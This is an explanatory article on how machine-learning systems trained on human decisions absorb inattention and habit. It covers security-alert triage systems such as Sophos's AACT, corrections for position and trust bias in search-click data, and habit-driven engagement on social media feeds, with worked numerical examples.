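By 2023, hospitals had tried filters trained on doctors' responses only in research, but at least one computer security company, Sophos, makes daily use of a filter trained on its analysts' decisions. Sophos monitors other organisations' networks, and its software predicts how an analyst would handle each alert. If the analyst would probably close the alert, the software closes it before the analyst does.

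A security operations centre is a team that watches computers and networks for signs of attack. Security tools send the team alerts, for example when someone logs in from an unfamiliar place, and an analyst decides whether to close each alert or investigate it. Analysts call this triage.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in Britain. Fourteen of those surveyed agreed that their tools often report a security event when there wasn't one, and two disagreed. The title comes from an interviewee who put the share of false positives at 99% and added that "we still have to look at them". Other estimates varied a lot. One survey respondent estimated that 1 in every 100 alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 50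 in every 200.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected what it was built to detect but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. Interviewees distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, so the 99% doesn't measure how often the tools were wrong. One benign trigger came from a customer that sold a product called a drop table (a fold-down side table, the analyst assumed). "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm.

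Whether an alert matters often depends on facts about the business, such as what it sells or which days its staff work. Analysts know these facts, which the tool lacks, and that is a good reason for it to learn from their decisions.

However, the interviews suggest that analysts pay more attention to some alerts than others. They start with the tools they trust, and they respect alarms from rules they wrote themselves. They have less respect for commercial products that describe an alarm in one sentence and keep their logic secret, and one analyst said a vague alarm may lead to no action. This uneven attention can distort a ranking, but the interviews do not show how common it is or whether the neglected alerts are more dangerous.

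Analysts sometimes pass alerts on by default rather than close them. Some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which encourages them to close alerts quickly. But interviewees at companies that monitor other organisations' networks said that analysts pass on many doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. Sophos is such a company, so its records may contain needless investigations as well as hasty dismissals.

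### How AACT predicts an investigation

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the Sophos system. When a Sophos analyst thinks an alert is a real threat, they add it to an investigation, which goes to the customer with advice on what to fix. Any alert the analyst leaves out is immediately labeled benign, whether the analyst studied it for ten minutes or barely looked at it. AACT predicts whether an analyst will add an alert to an investigation.

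The system first sorts alerts into categories, about 4,000 in all, according to the rule that raised them or the alert's title. It then calculates an investigation rate for the alert's category:

investigation rate = alerts that analysts investigated ÷ alerts that analysts resolved

The system does this for the past day, week and month, both for the customer concerned and for all customers together. It calculates similar rates for each user account or machine named in the alert and keeps the highest, because a single compromised account is enough to make an alert worth investigating. Other inputs include how often analysts labeled similar alerts malicious, how long ago the category last appeared and how late in a typical attack the reported behaviour would occur.

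Because AACT uses recent rates, Sophos does not have to retrain the model often. An internet address may belong to an attacker this week and be harmless next month, so a model that memorised addresses would soon be out of date. AACT instead looks up what analysts have recently done with alerts involving each address.

The investigation rate is the recorded rate in the three-number model, so it reflects both how often alerts merit investigation and how much attention analysts give them. Turcotte and colleagues found that the customer's own rate for the category influenced the predictions more than any other input. Because the counts are at most five minutes old, the rate falls almost at once if analysts start to neglect a category, and new alerts in that category will tend to get lower scores without any retraining.

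A category with no history gets a rate of zero, the same as one that analysts have always dismissed. Other inputs, such as the number of recent alerts, can help the model distinguish the two, but Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a statistical estimate would be more principled.

A set of decision trees combines the inputs into a probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. AACT closes the alert if the probability falls below a threshold, and otherwise puts it in the analysts' queue, which lists the highest scores first. The analysts' actions then update the rates. Sophos sets the threshold according to how many mistakes it will accept. In tests on past data, a threshold that closed 34% of all alerts would have closed 1.5% of the alerts that analysts had investigated.

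In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them. It wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved an investigation (its false negative rate), which Turcotte and colleagues put at less than one alert per customer per week. They do not give a total, but if about 13% of all alerts deserved an investigation, as in their development data, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700.

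### Removing its own closures, and checking a sample

AACT has two safeguards against learning from its own decisions. First, Sophos removes the alerts that AACT closed from the next version's training data. Otherwise those alerts would be labeled benign in the training data even though no analyst had labeled them.

This safeguard skews the training data. The development data began with 1,202,868 alerts, and AACT had closed 728,834 of them. Removing those left 474,034 and raised the share that analysts had investigated from 13% to 34%. A model trained only on the remaining alerts would learn from a more dangerous mix than it handles in practice. It would also learn nothing more about the kinds of alert it always closes, which is the apple-tasting problem again.

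The second safeguard addresses this by sending analysts an audit sample of the alerts AACT would otherwise have closed. The analysts' decisions provide new training labels and an estimate of the false negative rate. The sample contains equal numbers from each category, so common categories do not crowd out rare ones.

A sample like this needs reweighting to give an overall error rate. Suppose AACT would close 10,000 alerts in one category and 100 in another, and analysts check 50 of each. They find one mistake in the first group and five in the second, or 6% of the alerts they checked. But each checked alert in the first group represents 200 closures, while each in the second represents two. The estimated total is 210 mistakes in 10,100 closures, or about 2%. Turcotte and colleagues do not report the size of their sample or whether they reweighted it, so it is hard to judge how precise the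 1.36% is.

### What the 1.36% leaves out

The audit compares AACT's decisions with analysts' decisions, so the 1.36% measures how often AACT closes an alert that an analyst would have investigated. If both dismiss a real attack, the closure counts as correct.

If inattentive analysts overlook the same share of real threats in the audit sample as in the ordinary queue, they undercount AACT's misses and successes in the same proportion, and the measured miss rate is still correct. But AACT puts high-scoring alerts at the top of the queue, and analysts may well look at those more carefully. Suppose they examine 90% of the high-scoring alerts but only 30% of the audited ones, and dismiss the rest. A measured rate of 1.36% would then correspond to a true rate of about 4%. Nobody has measured the real attention levels. Planted test items with known answers could measure them, but Turcotte and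 colleagues do not mention using any.

The screen could also influence the analysts' answers. For each alert, it shows a threat score from 0 to 10 and the main reasons for it, such as how often analysts investigated similar alerts. Turcotte and colleagues do not say whether analysts see the score on audited alerts. If they do, those who see a low score know that colleagues have usually dismissed similar alerts, and may be quicker to dismiss this one.

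Turcotte and colleagues report that customers usually notice mislabeled alerts and that Sophos corrects the labels before it next trains the model. But customers probably catch needless investigations more easily than missed attacks, because Sophos sends them the investigations. A customer can report an attack that Sophos dismissed only after finding out about it some other way.

An attack usually sets off several alerts, so closing one by mistake often does no harm. In all but two cases, AACT passed on other alerts from the same event. Turcotte and colleagues trace both missed events to alerts that analysts had mislabeled. They explain that a wrong label can immediately distort the rates AACT uses to score later alerts, while the correction may come only afterwards. The two cases are evidence that analysts' mistakes can spread through the system, but the study does not establish whether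 fatigue or something else caused those mistakes.

Analysts make mistakes even when someone is watching. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a working security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each one indicated an actual security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could seldom give a correct justification. The figure is rough because there were so few participants, and the mistakes include both harmless alarms judged to be problems and problems judged to be harmless. Still, it suggests that a system could agree with analysts and be wrong fairly often.

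One test of AACT used labels that did not depend on analysts' judgments. Researchers in Austria had staged attacks on eight test networks and recorded which of about 2.7 million alerts came from the attacks. AACT closed 95% of the alerts in the test portion and missed 9% of those caused by attacks. A simple rule based only on each category's past rate closed the same number but missed 12%. The test does not show how AACT performs with bad labels, because it assumed that an analyst correctly labeled every alert within 16 minutes.

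Turcotte and colleagues propose making the system less sensitive to analysts' mistakes by giving more weight to experienced analysts, and by trusting a category's history more when several analysts have reached the same verdict. They list both ideas as future work, and no one appears to have published a test of either.

The second idea should help against one careless or badly trained analyst, but it would do little about a habit that everyone shares. In the three-number model, 12% of type B alerts are real and analysts look at 30% of them. If ten analysts each handle one type B alert, there is a 69% chance that all ten will dismiss theirs, compared with 28% if they all looked carefully. The weighting would count this unanimity as extra evidence that type B is harmless.

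### Learning when to ask an analyst

AACT asks analysts about everything above a fixed threshold. A system can instead learn which cases to pass on, an approach called learning to defer. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues built a version that keeps adjusting to analysts' feedback (*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, 2025).

The L2DHF system works in three stages. First, four classifiers together give each alert a priority, from critical down to normal. The system then checks whether an analyst has already handled an identical alert and, if so, uses that analyst's answer. For the remaining alerts, a reinforcement-learning agent decides whether to accept the classifiers' priority or ask the analyst.

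The agent gets no points if it doesn't ask the analyst about an alert. If it asks, its reward depends on whether the analyst changes the alert's priority. It gets 9 points if the analyst raises a misjudged alert to critical, and fewer points for corrections to less serious levels. It loses 5 points if the analyst agrees with the classifiers, because the question wasted the analyst's time.

Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of work on two public collections of network traffic, with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who had 48 minutes an hour to review them. They compared L2DHF with a fixed rule that sends an alert to the analyst whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agree. On the first collection, L2DHF gave the right priority to 97.7% of the critical alerts it processed, compared with 86.4% for the fixed rule. It also learned to send the analyst fewer alerts,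 from about 16 an hour early on to 10 by the end.

On the second collection, L2DHF scored 100% on critical alerts and the fixed rule scored 60%. The 100% is misleading because the analyst ran out of time and L2DHF never processed 90% of the alerts, including 37% of the critical ones. The unprocessed alerts kept the classifiers' original priority, which was right only 62% of the time for critical alerts. Counting all the critical alerts, L2DHF got about 86% right, which is still a large improvement over the fixed rule's roughly 60%.

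Whenever the agent asks, the simulated analyst returns the correct label from the data set. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that real analysts make mistakes, especially when overloaded, and that their system would store a wrong answer permanently and reuse it.

The reward could also teach the agent the wrong lesson. Suppose a hurried analyst sometimes confirms the suggested priority without looking. The agent then loses 5 points even if the priority was wrong, just as if it had asked a pointless question. Let m be the chance that the classifiers have misjudged a critical alert, and let a be the chance that the analyst looks. If the analyst confirms everything else, the average immediate reward for asking is

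9·a·m − 5·(1 − a·m) = 14·a·m − 5

If the analyst is perfectly attentive, asking for help is worthwhile when the probability that the classifiers are wrong is above about 36%. If the analyst looks only half the time, that probability has to be above 71%. If the analyst looks less than 36% of the time, asking is never worthwhile, even when the classifiers are certainly wrong. The agent would learn to stop asking inattentive analysts for help, and the drop in questions would look like an efficiency gain.

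Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that a system by Kim and Dán, which asks for analysts' feedback on the alerts most important to a decision, also relied on simulation. The paper cites AACT as a case of learning from analysts' actions in a working centre.

### Language models and analysts' past verdicts

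Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) argue in *CORTEX* that purely statistical models trained on analysts' decisions can fail on new kinds of attack and need a large, well-kept history of those decisions. Many developers now instead use language models, which can look up evidence about each alert and reason about it. These models may still repeat the analysts' mistakes, depending on how the developers train and score them.

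Some recent tests check systems against known answers instead of analysts' verdicts, so a mistake that analysts tend to make cannot become the right answer. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) scored language models on 135 alerts from two public data sets. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) gives each system one alert and has it search security logs for evidence, then checks its verdict against a record of the attacks. But public data sets leave out much of what makes an alert harmless at a particular company, such as a product whose name, "drop table", is also a database command.

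*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) takes the opposite approach and learns from the records of one large company's analysts. Without being retrained, a language model reads 100 past alerts with the analysts' verdicts and writes itself a set of triage instructions. It then tests the instructions and revises them based on where it disagreed with the analysts. The final version must escalate every alert in the 100 that an analyst escalated. If no version does, all alerts go to people.

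The researchers tested the instructions on 150 later alerts in each of four categories, again treating the analysts' verdicts as the correct answers. Recall is the share of alerts escalated by analysts that the model also escalated.

| Type of alert | Escalated by analysts | Recall | Agreement with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% | 63% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 81% | 78% |
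| Password theft | 19 | 100% | 54% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The model missed about 12 of the 60 escalations for suspicious programs, so a perfect score on past alerts does not guarantee one on later alerts. The perfect score in the last row is based on only five cases. Agreement on password theft was low because the model escalated about half of the harmless alerts, most of which involved programs it had not seen before. Escalating such alerts wastes analysts' time, but it is safer than closing them.

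REFINE's strict requirement gives some protection against inattention. AACT averages analysts' decisions, so many careless dismissals can outweigh a few careful escalations. In REFINE, a single escalation rules out any instructions that would miss it. Even if analysts looked at only 30% of type B alerts, a random sample of 100 would contain at least one escalation about 97% of the time.

The requirement does not cover an attack that the analyst dismissed. REFINE counts escalating such an attack as an error and may revise the instructions to prevent this. Chen and colleagues treat disagreements between analysts as legitimate differences in standards or context, not as mistakes. When two similar alerts received different verdicts, they tell the model to look for a difference between the alerts that explains the verdicts and turn it into a rule. That makes sense if one analyst knew something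 about the business. But if one analyst was just in a hurry, the model has been told to find a reason that doesn't exist, and the resulting rule may still look sensible.

Like Sophos, Chen and colleagues plan for people to check a sample of the alerts that the model closes. If the checks reveal a missed threat, the model writes new instructions from the company's latest records. Unless someone first removes the model's own closures from those records, the model will partly be learning from its own decisions.

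## Search results: clicks that depend on where people look

Search engines have much the same problem as alert queues. They put the items they rate highest at the top, people look there first, and the log records only what people clicked. But search researchers have spent two decades measuring where people look, and they have developed a mathematical correction for uneven attention.

### Where people look

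Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, compared people's clicks with their eye movements and concluded that clicks are informative but biased. The same team gives a fuller account in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). Students at Cornell University used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while a camera tracked their eyes. The 29 students with usable recordings mostly read from the top down. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. They looked at lower results less, with another drop after about the sixth, where they had to scroll.

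That could be good judgement, since Google usually puts the better result first. So the researchers studied a second group, which gave 16 usable recordings, and secretly changed the order of the results for some of the students. Some saw the normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges rated the results. Across the normal and swapped pages, when the judges preferred the first result, students who clicked only one of the top two chose the first 34 times and the second twice. When the judges preferred the second result, these students still chose the first 15 times and the second 9 times.

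Relevance did affect where the students clicked. With the results in reverse order, the average click moved down from rank 2.66 to rank 4.03. But the students did not move down far enough to compensate, and the results they clicked were less relevant on average.

Position bias means that lower results get fewer clicks because fewer people look at them. A separate effect, trust bias, makes people more likely to click a result they have looked at if the search engine ranked it highly. Both effects can occur when users are not tired, and the experiment did not measure tiredness.

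One early remedy was to use clicks only to compare results. Students who clicked the third result had looked at the second 83% of the time, so skipping the second suggests that they preferred the third. These preferences matched the judges' in 81% of cases, not far below the 89.5% at which the judges matched each other. But the comparisons always favor a lower result over a higher one, so a system trained on them tends to reverse the displayed order.

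### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from the position-based model:

P(click) = p_k · r

Here p_k is the probability that a user examines the result at rank k, and r is the result's relevance, the chance that a user who examines it will want it. This is the three-number model with d = 0 and attention that depends only on rank.

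Inverse propensity weighting counts each click at rank k as 1/p_k clicks, where p_k is the probability that a user examines the result at that rank. This recovers relevance because the probability of a click is p_k times the result's relevance. Suppose a search engine shows a page 100 times. The result at rank 1 has an examination probability of 1.0 and a relevance of 0.3, so it gets 30 clicks. The result at rank 5 has an examination probability of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.5, so it gets 10. A system trained on raw clicks would keep the less relevant result on top. With weighting, the result at rank 1 still has 30 clicks, but the 10 clicks at rank 5 count as 50, so the system would rank the more relevant result higher.

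To train a ranking system this way, the researchers score each candidate ranking by adding up the positions it gives to relevant results, so a lower total is better. The log includes only the relevant results that users clicked, so the researchers divide the candidate's position for each one by p_k for the rank where the user saw it. A relevant result enters the sum with probability p_k and is weighted by 1/p_k, so on average it counts once, wherever the old system had put it. This makes the estimate unbiased, provided that every relevant result had some chance of being examined. Results without clicks add nothing to the sum, so the researchers don't have to decide whether a user rejected them or never saw them.

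In simulations based on expert-rated search data from Yahoo, a system trained on weighted clicks kept improving as the data grew and approached the quality of one trained on the experts' ratings, while a system trained on unweighted clicks stopped improving. Random misclicks did little harm as long as they were equally likely at every rank. The weighted method kept its advantage even when about 60% of clicks landed on irrelevant results.

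### Swapping results to measure attention

The method needs the values of p_k, which the ordinary log does not contain. Joachims and colleagues get them by having the engine swap the top result with the one at rank k in a small, random share of searches. If the results that normally come first get 30 clicks per 100 displays at the top and 6 per 100 at rank 5, then people examine rank 5 a fifth as often as rank 1, because the results are the same in both positions. These ratios are enough, since multiplying every p_k by the same number does not change the order of candidate rankings.

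The researchers tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week they swapped results among the first 21 ranks to estimate how likely users were to look at each rank, and the lowest probability was about 0.12. They then trained two systems on about 7,200 clicks, one with the clicks weighted and one without, and showed users lists that mixed results from both. Users clicked more of the weighted system's results on 95 queries and more of the other's on 60, with 102 ties. This is good evidence, but the test was small and success was again measured by clicks.

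Small examination probabilities make the estimate noisy. In the example with 30 and 10 clicks, the result at rank 5 might easily get 7 clicks by chance instead of 10, which would lower its weighted total from 50 to 35. With only 100 displays, the weighted totals come out in the wrong order roughly one time in ten. If people examined rank 5 only 2% of the time, the result there would get one click on average, and each click would count as 50. More than a third of the time it would get no clicks, and the estimate would be zero.

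The usual remedy is clipping, which raises any probability below some floor to that floor. This makes the estimate slightly biased but much less noisy. In the Yahoo simulations, setting small probabilities too low could do much more harm than setting them too high, which did little.

Swapping also gives some users worse results. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by using the logs of several ranking systems that a company has already run. If two of the systems put the same result at different ranks, their logs contain something close to a swap.

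### Clicks that come from trust

Weighting corrects for results that people did not look at, but not for clicks they made because a result was at the top. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, add these clicks to the model by letting a user who examines an irrelevant result click it anyway, with a probability that depends on its rank. They fitted the model to search logs from Gmail and Google Drive and found that users nearly always clicked the relevant results they examined, at any rank, but clicked irrelevant ones much more often near the top.

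Suppose that in the earlier example, users who examine an irrelevant result click it 40% of the time at rank 1 but never at rank 5. The top result now gets 58 clicks, 30 from users who want it and 28 from users who don't. The weighted total for the result at rank 5 is still 50, so the two results are again in the wrong order.

No other weight for rank 1 would fix this in general. A completely irrelevant result there would get 40 clicks, and no positive weight can turn 40 into zero. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) proves that no set of weights can remove trust bias, and proposes subtracting as well as dividing. At rank 1, the correction subtracts the 40 clicks that trust alone would produce and divides the remaining 18 by 0.6, which gives 30. Each time a result is shown at a trusted rank and not clicked, the correction lowers the result's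 score.

Swaps cannot supply the numbers for this correction, because moving a result changes both how many people look at it and how much they trust it. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues instead use a procedure that alternates between guessing which results users examined and found relevant, and refitting the model to those guesses. Their own, simpler correction gives less weight to clicks at trusted ranks. In a live test on Gmail search, with about 100 million queries for each version, it raised the share of searches that ended in a click by 0.33% compared with weights from swaps. The gain is statistically significant but tiny, and clicks are an awkward measure of success for a method designed to discount some of them.

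### Baidu's search logs

Most tests of these corrections use clicks from simulated users who behave as the correction assumes. The Chinese search engine Baidu has released logs of more than 1.2 billion real searches, along with expert ratings of results for about 7,000 queries. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained ranking systems on part of the logs and scored the systems against the expert ratings.

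The table shows their results for systems that learn from one result at a time. A two-tower model has one part that estimates the effect of position and another that estimates relevance. The two parts learn together to predict clicks, but only the relevance part ranks results. RegressionEM also estimates both by alternating between them. The expert score adds up the ratings of the first ten results, with more weight on those ranked higher.

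| Method | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Expert score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| RegressionEM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Random order | – | 6.69 |
| BM25, a keyword-matching formula | – | 9.54 |

All three corrections predicted clicks better than no correction. By the experts' ratings, however, weighting was slightly worse than no correction, and the other two were not significantly better. BM25, which doesn't learn from clicks, beat every click-trained system in the study, including those that had BM25's scores among their inputs.

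The choice of correction mattered more when the researchers trained whole language models on the clicks, but correction did not always help. The two-tower method raised the expert score from 7.25 to 7.46, while weighting lowered it to 6.30, less than a random order scored. The best language model scored 8.48 and was trained on whole lists of results with no correction.

The logs certainly contain position bias, since several ways of estimating it gave similar answers. Perhaps the position-based model is too simple for real users. The experts' ratings may also be a poor test of what a system can learn from clicks. The logs cover only the ten results that users saw, while the experts also rated documents from much further down the list, which are presumably much less relevant. A keyword formula is well suited to separating relevant pages from clearly irrelevant ones, but the click-trained systems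 had little training in it. Only about 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. The experts may also have wanted different things than the users did.

The Baidu tests show that a system can get better at predicting people's responses, for a sound reason, without getting better at giving the answers experts would call right. The tests don't refute the mathematics, and Hager, Deffayet and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to this data.

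Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a milder correction on the same Baidu logs. Their entry, described in *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, finished among the top three in a competition on the data. They suspected that invalid clicks and other disturbances were distorting the weights their system learned, so they set the weights by hand, using the click rate at each rank. The weights rose from 1 at the top to only 2.51 at rank 10. The competition did not test the entry against an uncorrected version, so the weights may have had little to do with its success.

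### When users differ

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examines when the correction can work. It investigates reports that two-tower models get worse when they learn from the clicks of a better search engine. One reason is that a good engine may always put the same result in the same place. The log then doesn't contain enough information to separate relevance from attention, just as in the three-number model. Separating them requires the same result, or at least very similar results, to appear at different ranks. The paper finds that a good engine does no harm when this condition holds and the model describes users correctly. If the model is wrong about users, the engine's ranking can amplify the error.

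Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, drop the assumption that all users are equally attentive. An average examination probability works if everyone searches for the same things, but fails if users differ both in how far they read and in what they search for. Giving each user a separate weight removes the bias but makes the estimate noisy, because some users hardly ever look at the lower ranks. Niu and colleagues instead calculate an average for each query, weighting each user's attention by how often that user makes the query. They prove that this is unbiased and less noisy than per-user weights, assuming that users agree on what is relevant.

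Corrections can also leave some bias undetected. In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) estimate how much bias remains in a system's relevance scores and penalise it during training. They report better rankings on standard benchmarks, especially where position bias and trust bias interact strongly.

### What a tired operator would require

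For operators, day and night shifts take the place of users, and types of alert take the place of queries. Suppose that each shift handles half of all alerts, and that operators examine 90% of alerts by day and 20% by night and dismiss the rest. Type C alerts arrive mostly by day and type D mostly at night.

| | Type C | Type D |
|---|---|---|
| Share arriving by day | 80% | 20% |
| Alerts that merit action | 10% | 12% |
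| Average examination probability | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Recorded response rate | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| Corrected with the overall average (0.55) | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| Corrected with the type's own average | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Dividing by the overall average attention leaves the types in the wrong order. Using each type's own average corrects this, but someone has to measure attention on each shift.

Swapping alerts within the night queue would show how much less often operators look at the fifth alert than the first at night, but not how the night compares with the day. To compare the shifts, the centre would have to hold back some alerts at random so that both shifts saw the same mix, and it could do this only with alerts that can safely wait. Attention also depends on more than the shift. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (Fang, Agarwal and Joachims, 2018) extends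 the position-based model so that examination can vary with any recorded feature of the query or the user. For an operator, those features could include the hour and the length of the queue. The method needs logs from at least two ranking systems, and the choice between the systems must not depend on those features. A centre that switched to a stricter filter whenever it was busy would not meet this condition.

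It is harder to correct for operators who skip alerts because of their type. The position-based model assumes that attention depends on where a result appears, not on what it is, so moving a result can separate the effect of attention from that of relevance. If operators ignore a type of alert wherever and whenever it appears, moving those alerts doesn't change how much attention they get, and swapping positions can't show whether the type is useless or just neglected.

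The correction can also overestimate the rate. For the operator in the first section whose quick glances pick out every real alert, the recorded rate of 0.12 is already correct, and dividing it by 0.3 would give 0.40. An eye-tracker would not settle whether such a glance counts as examination, because it records where people look, not whether they took in enough to decide.

Weighting alone fails when operators accept by default. For suggestion P in the first section, it gives 0.90 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, which is impossible for a proportion. Subtracting the default acceptances first, as in the correction for trust bias, works. If operators accept 80% of suggestions without reading them, (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ 0.2 gives the true figure of 0.5.

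Planted test items could be used to estimate both the examination probability and the share of suggestions that operators accept unread. If operators accept every planted good suggestion and 80% of the planted bad ones, they accept 80% of suggestions unread, and the examination probability is the remaining 20%. This assumes that operators who look always judge correctly and that they treat test items like any others. Both numbers would also have to be measured separately wherever attention differs. With as many alert categories as Sophos has, 100 test items per category on each of three shifts would total about 1.2 million.

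## Social media feeds: predicting habitual clicks

Dividing search clicks by the probability that someone looked at the result works only if people judge the results they look at on their merits. On a social media feed, people look at most of what appears on the screen and respond to much of it out of habit. They like a friend's photo because they always do, or watch the next video because it has already started. If everyone has looked at a post, the probability of looking is one, and dividing by it doesn't change the click data.

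The three-number model still fits if *a* is the chance that a user thinks before responding and *d* is the chance that a user who doesn't think responds positively. But *d* now depends on the item. A hurried doctor closes every alert, whereas a user who isn't thinking is probably more likely to reply to an insult than to a recipe. Suppose users think about 30% of the posts they see, whether insults or recipes, and reply to 10% of those. If they reply automatically to 20% of the remaining insults and 5% of the remaining recipes, the log shows reply rates of 17% and 6.5%. A system trained on replies would therefore favor insults, even though users gave both kinds of post the same attention and valued them equally.

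### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

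Their model divides each user into a deliberate "system 2", which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive "system 1". An item is worth v on average to system 2, which gives up W, the value of doing something else, to see it. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user should leave, but each item has a probability p of hooking system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average, a visit works out as follows:

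items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each line covers the time after system 2 has had enough. It adds to the length of the visit and subtracts from the benefit. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
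| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, which improves until the user suddenly leaves for good. If the platform had instead found content that held system 2's interest for longer (q = 0.857 with p = 0), visits would also have grown to seven items, but the net benefit would have risen to 7. The platform can't tell these two changes apart from session length alone.

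Content can also become more moreish and more valuable at the same time. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the net benefit rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.88, where visits are longest.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, not to profit. It harms them because it takes their behavior to show what they want. The model is theoretical, and it assumes that users' real preferences are those of system 2 and that users can predict how much value they will get from a visit.

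### Choosing films against the clock

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether hurried choices produce a worse algorithm. They asked people online to choose four films from a set of 42, and promised them a link to watch one of their choices. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned recommender, such as "Amanda A.", whose name suggested a race and gender. People in the rushed group had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a timer that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a timer that counted in minutes.

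The researchers measured how much people favoured recommenders of their own race or gender. They then trained one random forest on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same set of people, whose choices were in neither model's training data. The first experiment had 981 participants of mixed backgrounds, and the second had 753 white men.

| | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking |
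|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unhurried | 0.9 points | 1.0 places |
| Experiment 1, rushed | 3.0 points | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2, unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| Experiment 2, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

In Experiment 1, rushing significantly increased the bias in people's choices, and the algorithm trained on those choices was also significantly more biased, as the researchers had predicted. Experiment 2 is harder to explain, because the algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased even though rushing did not make the men's choices more biased and neither group showed a significant bias.

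Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices, which can bring out a bias too small to detect in the raw data. Ranking also magnifies small differences. If people choose 18% of films with an own-group name and 17% of otherwise identical films without one, the name hardly affects any one choice, but a system that sorts by predicted choice rate puts every film with an own-group name above the matching film without one.

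This explains how a ranking can be biased when the choices look fair. It doesn't explain why rushing made the ranking more biased but not the choices. The researchers trained only one algorithm per condition in each experiment, so some of the difference could come from which people happened to be in each group.

It is also unclear how much of the effect was habit. One participant complained that the timer was too fast to read any of the recommendations, which is the older problem of people not looking. Five minutes for four films is not very hurried. In a larger repeat registered under the same title, Agan (2025) planned to recruit 3,200 white men and give some of the rushed participants only a minute. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

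A third experiment tested the full feedback loop. Another sample of white men chose films under time pressure. Some chose from a randomly ordered list and others from a list ranked by the algorithm trained on the rushed choices from experiment 2. The own-group advantage was 0.8 percentage points with the random list and 4.3 with the ranked one, because position bias magnified the preference the algorithm had learned.

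### Two Facebook algorithms

The same researchers looked for this pattern on Facebook by comparing the News Feed, which ranks posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they took more care over adding friends than over responding to posts. If automatic behaviour is the problem, the News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

The researchers held video calls with 662 American users, who shared their screens and rated the posts from people among the first 60 items in their feeds, from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Assistants noted the apparent race of each poster. Among posts that users wanted equally, those from people of the user's own race stood 1.19 places higher. That is a small shift in a list of 60, but even a post rated one standard deviation higher stood only 1.7 places higher. Friend suggestions for 436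 of the users showed no detectable bias. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims in a sample of 200, the gap was 1.11 places in the News Feed and again undetectable in friend suggestions, though less precisely measured.

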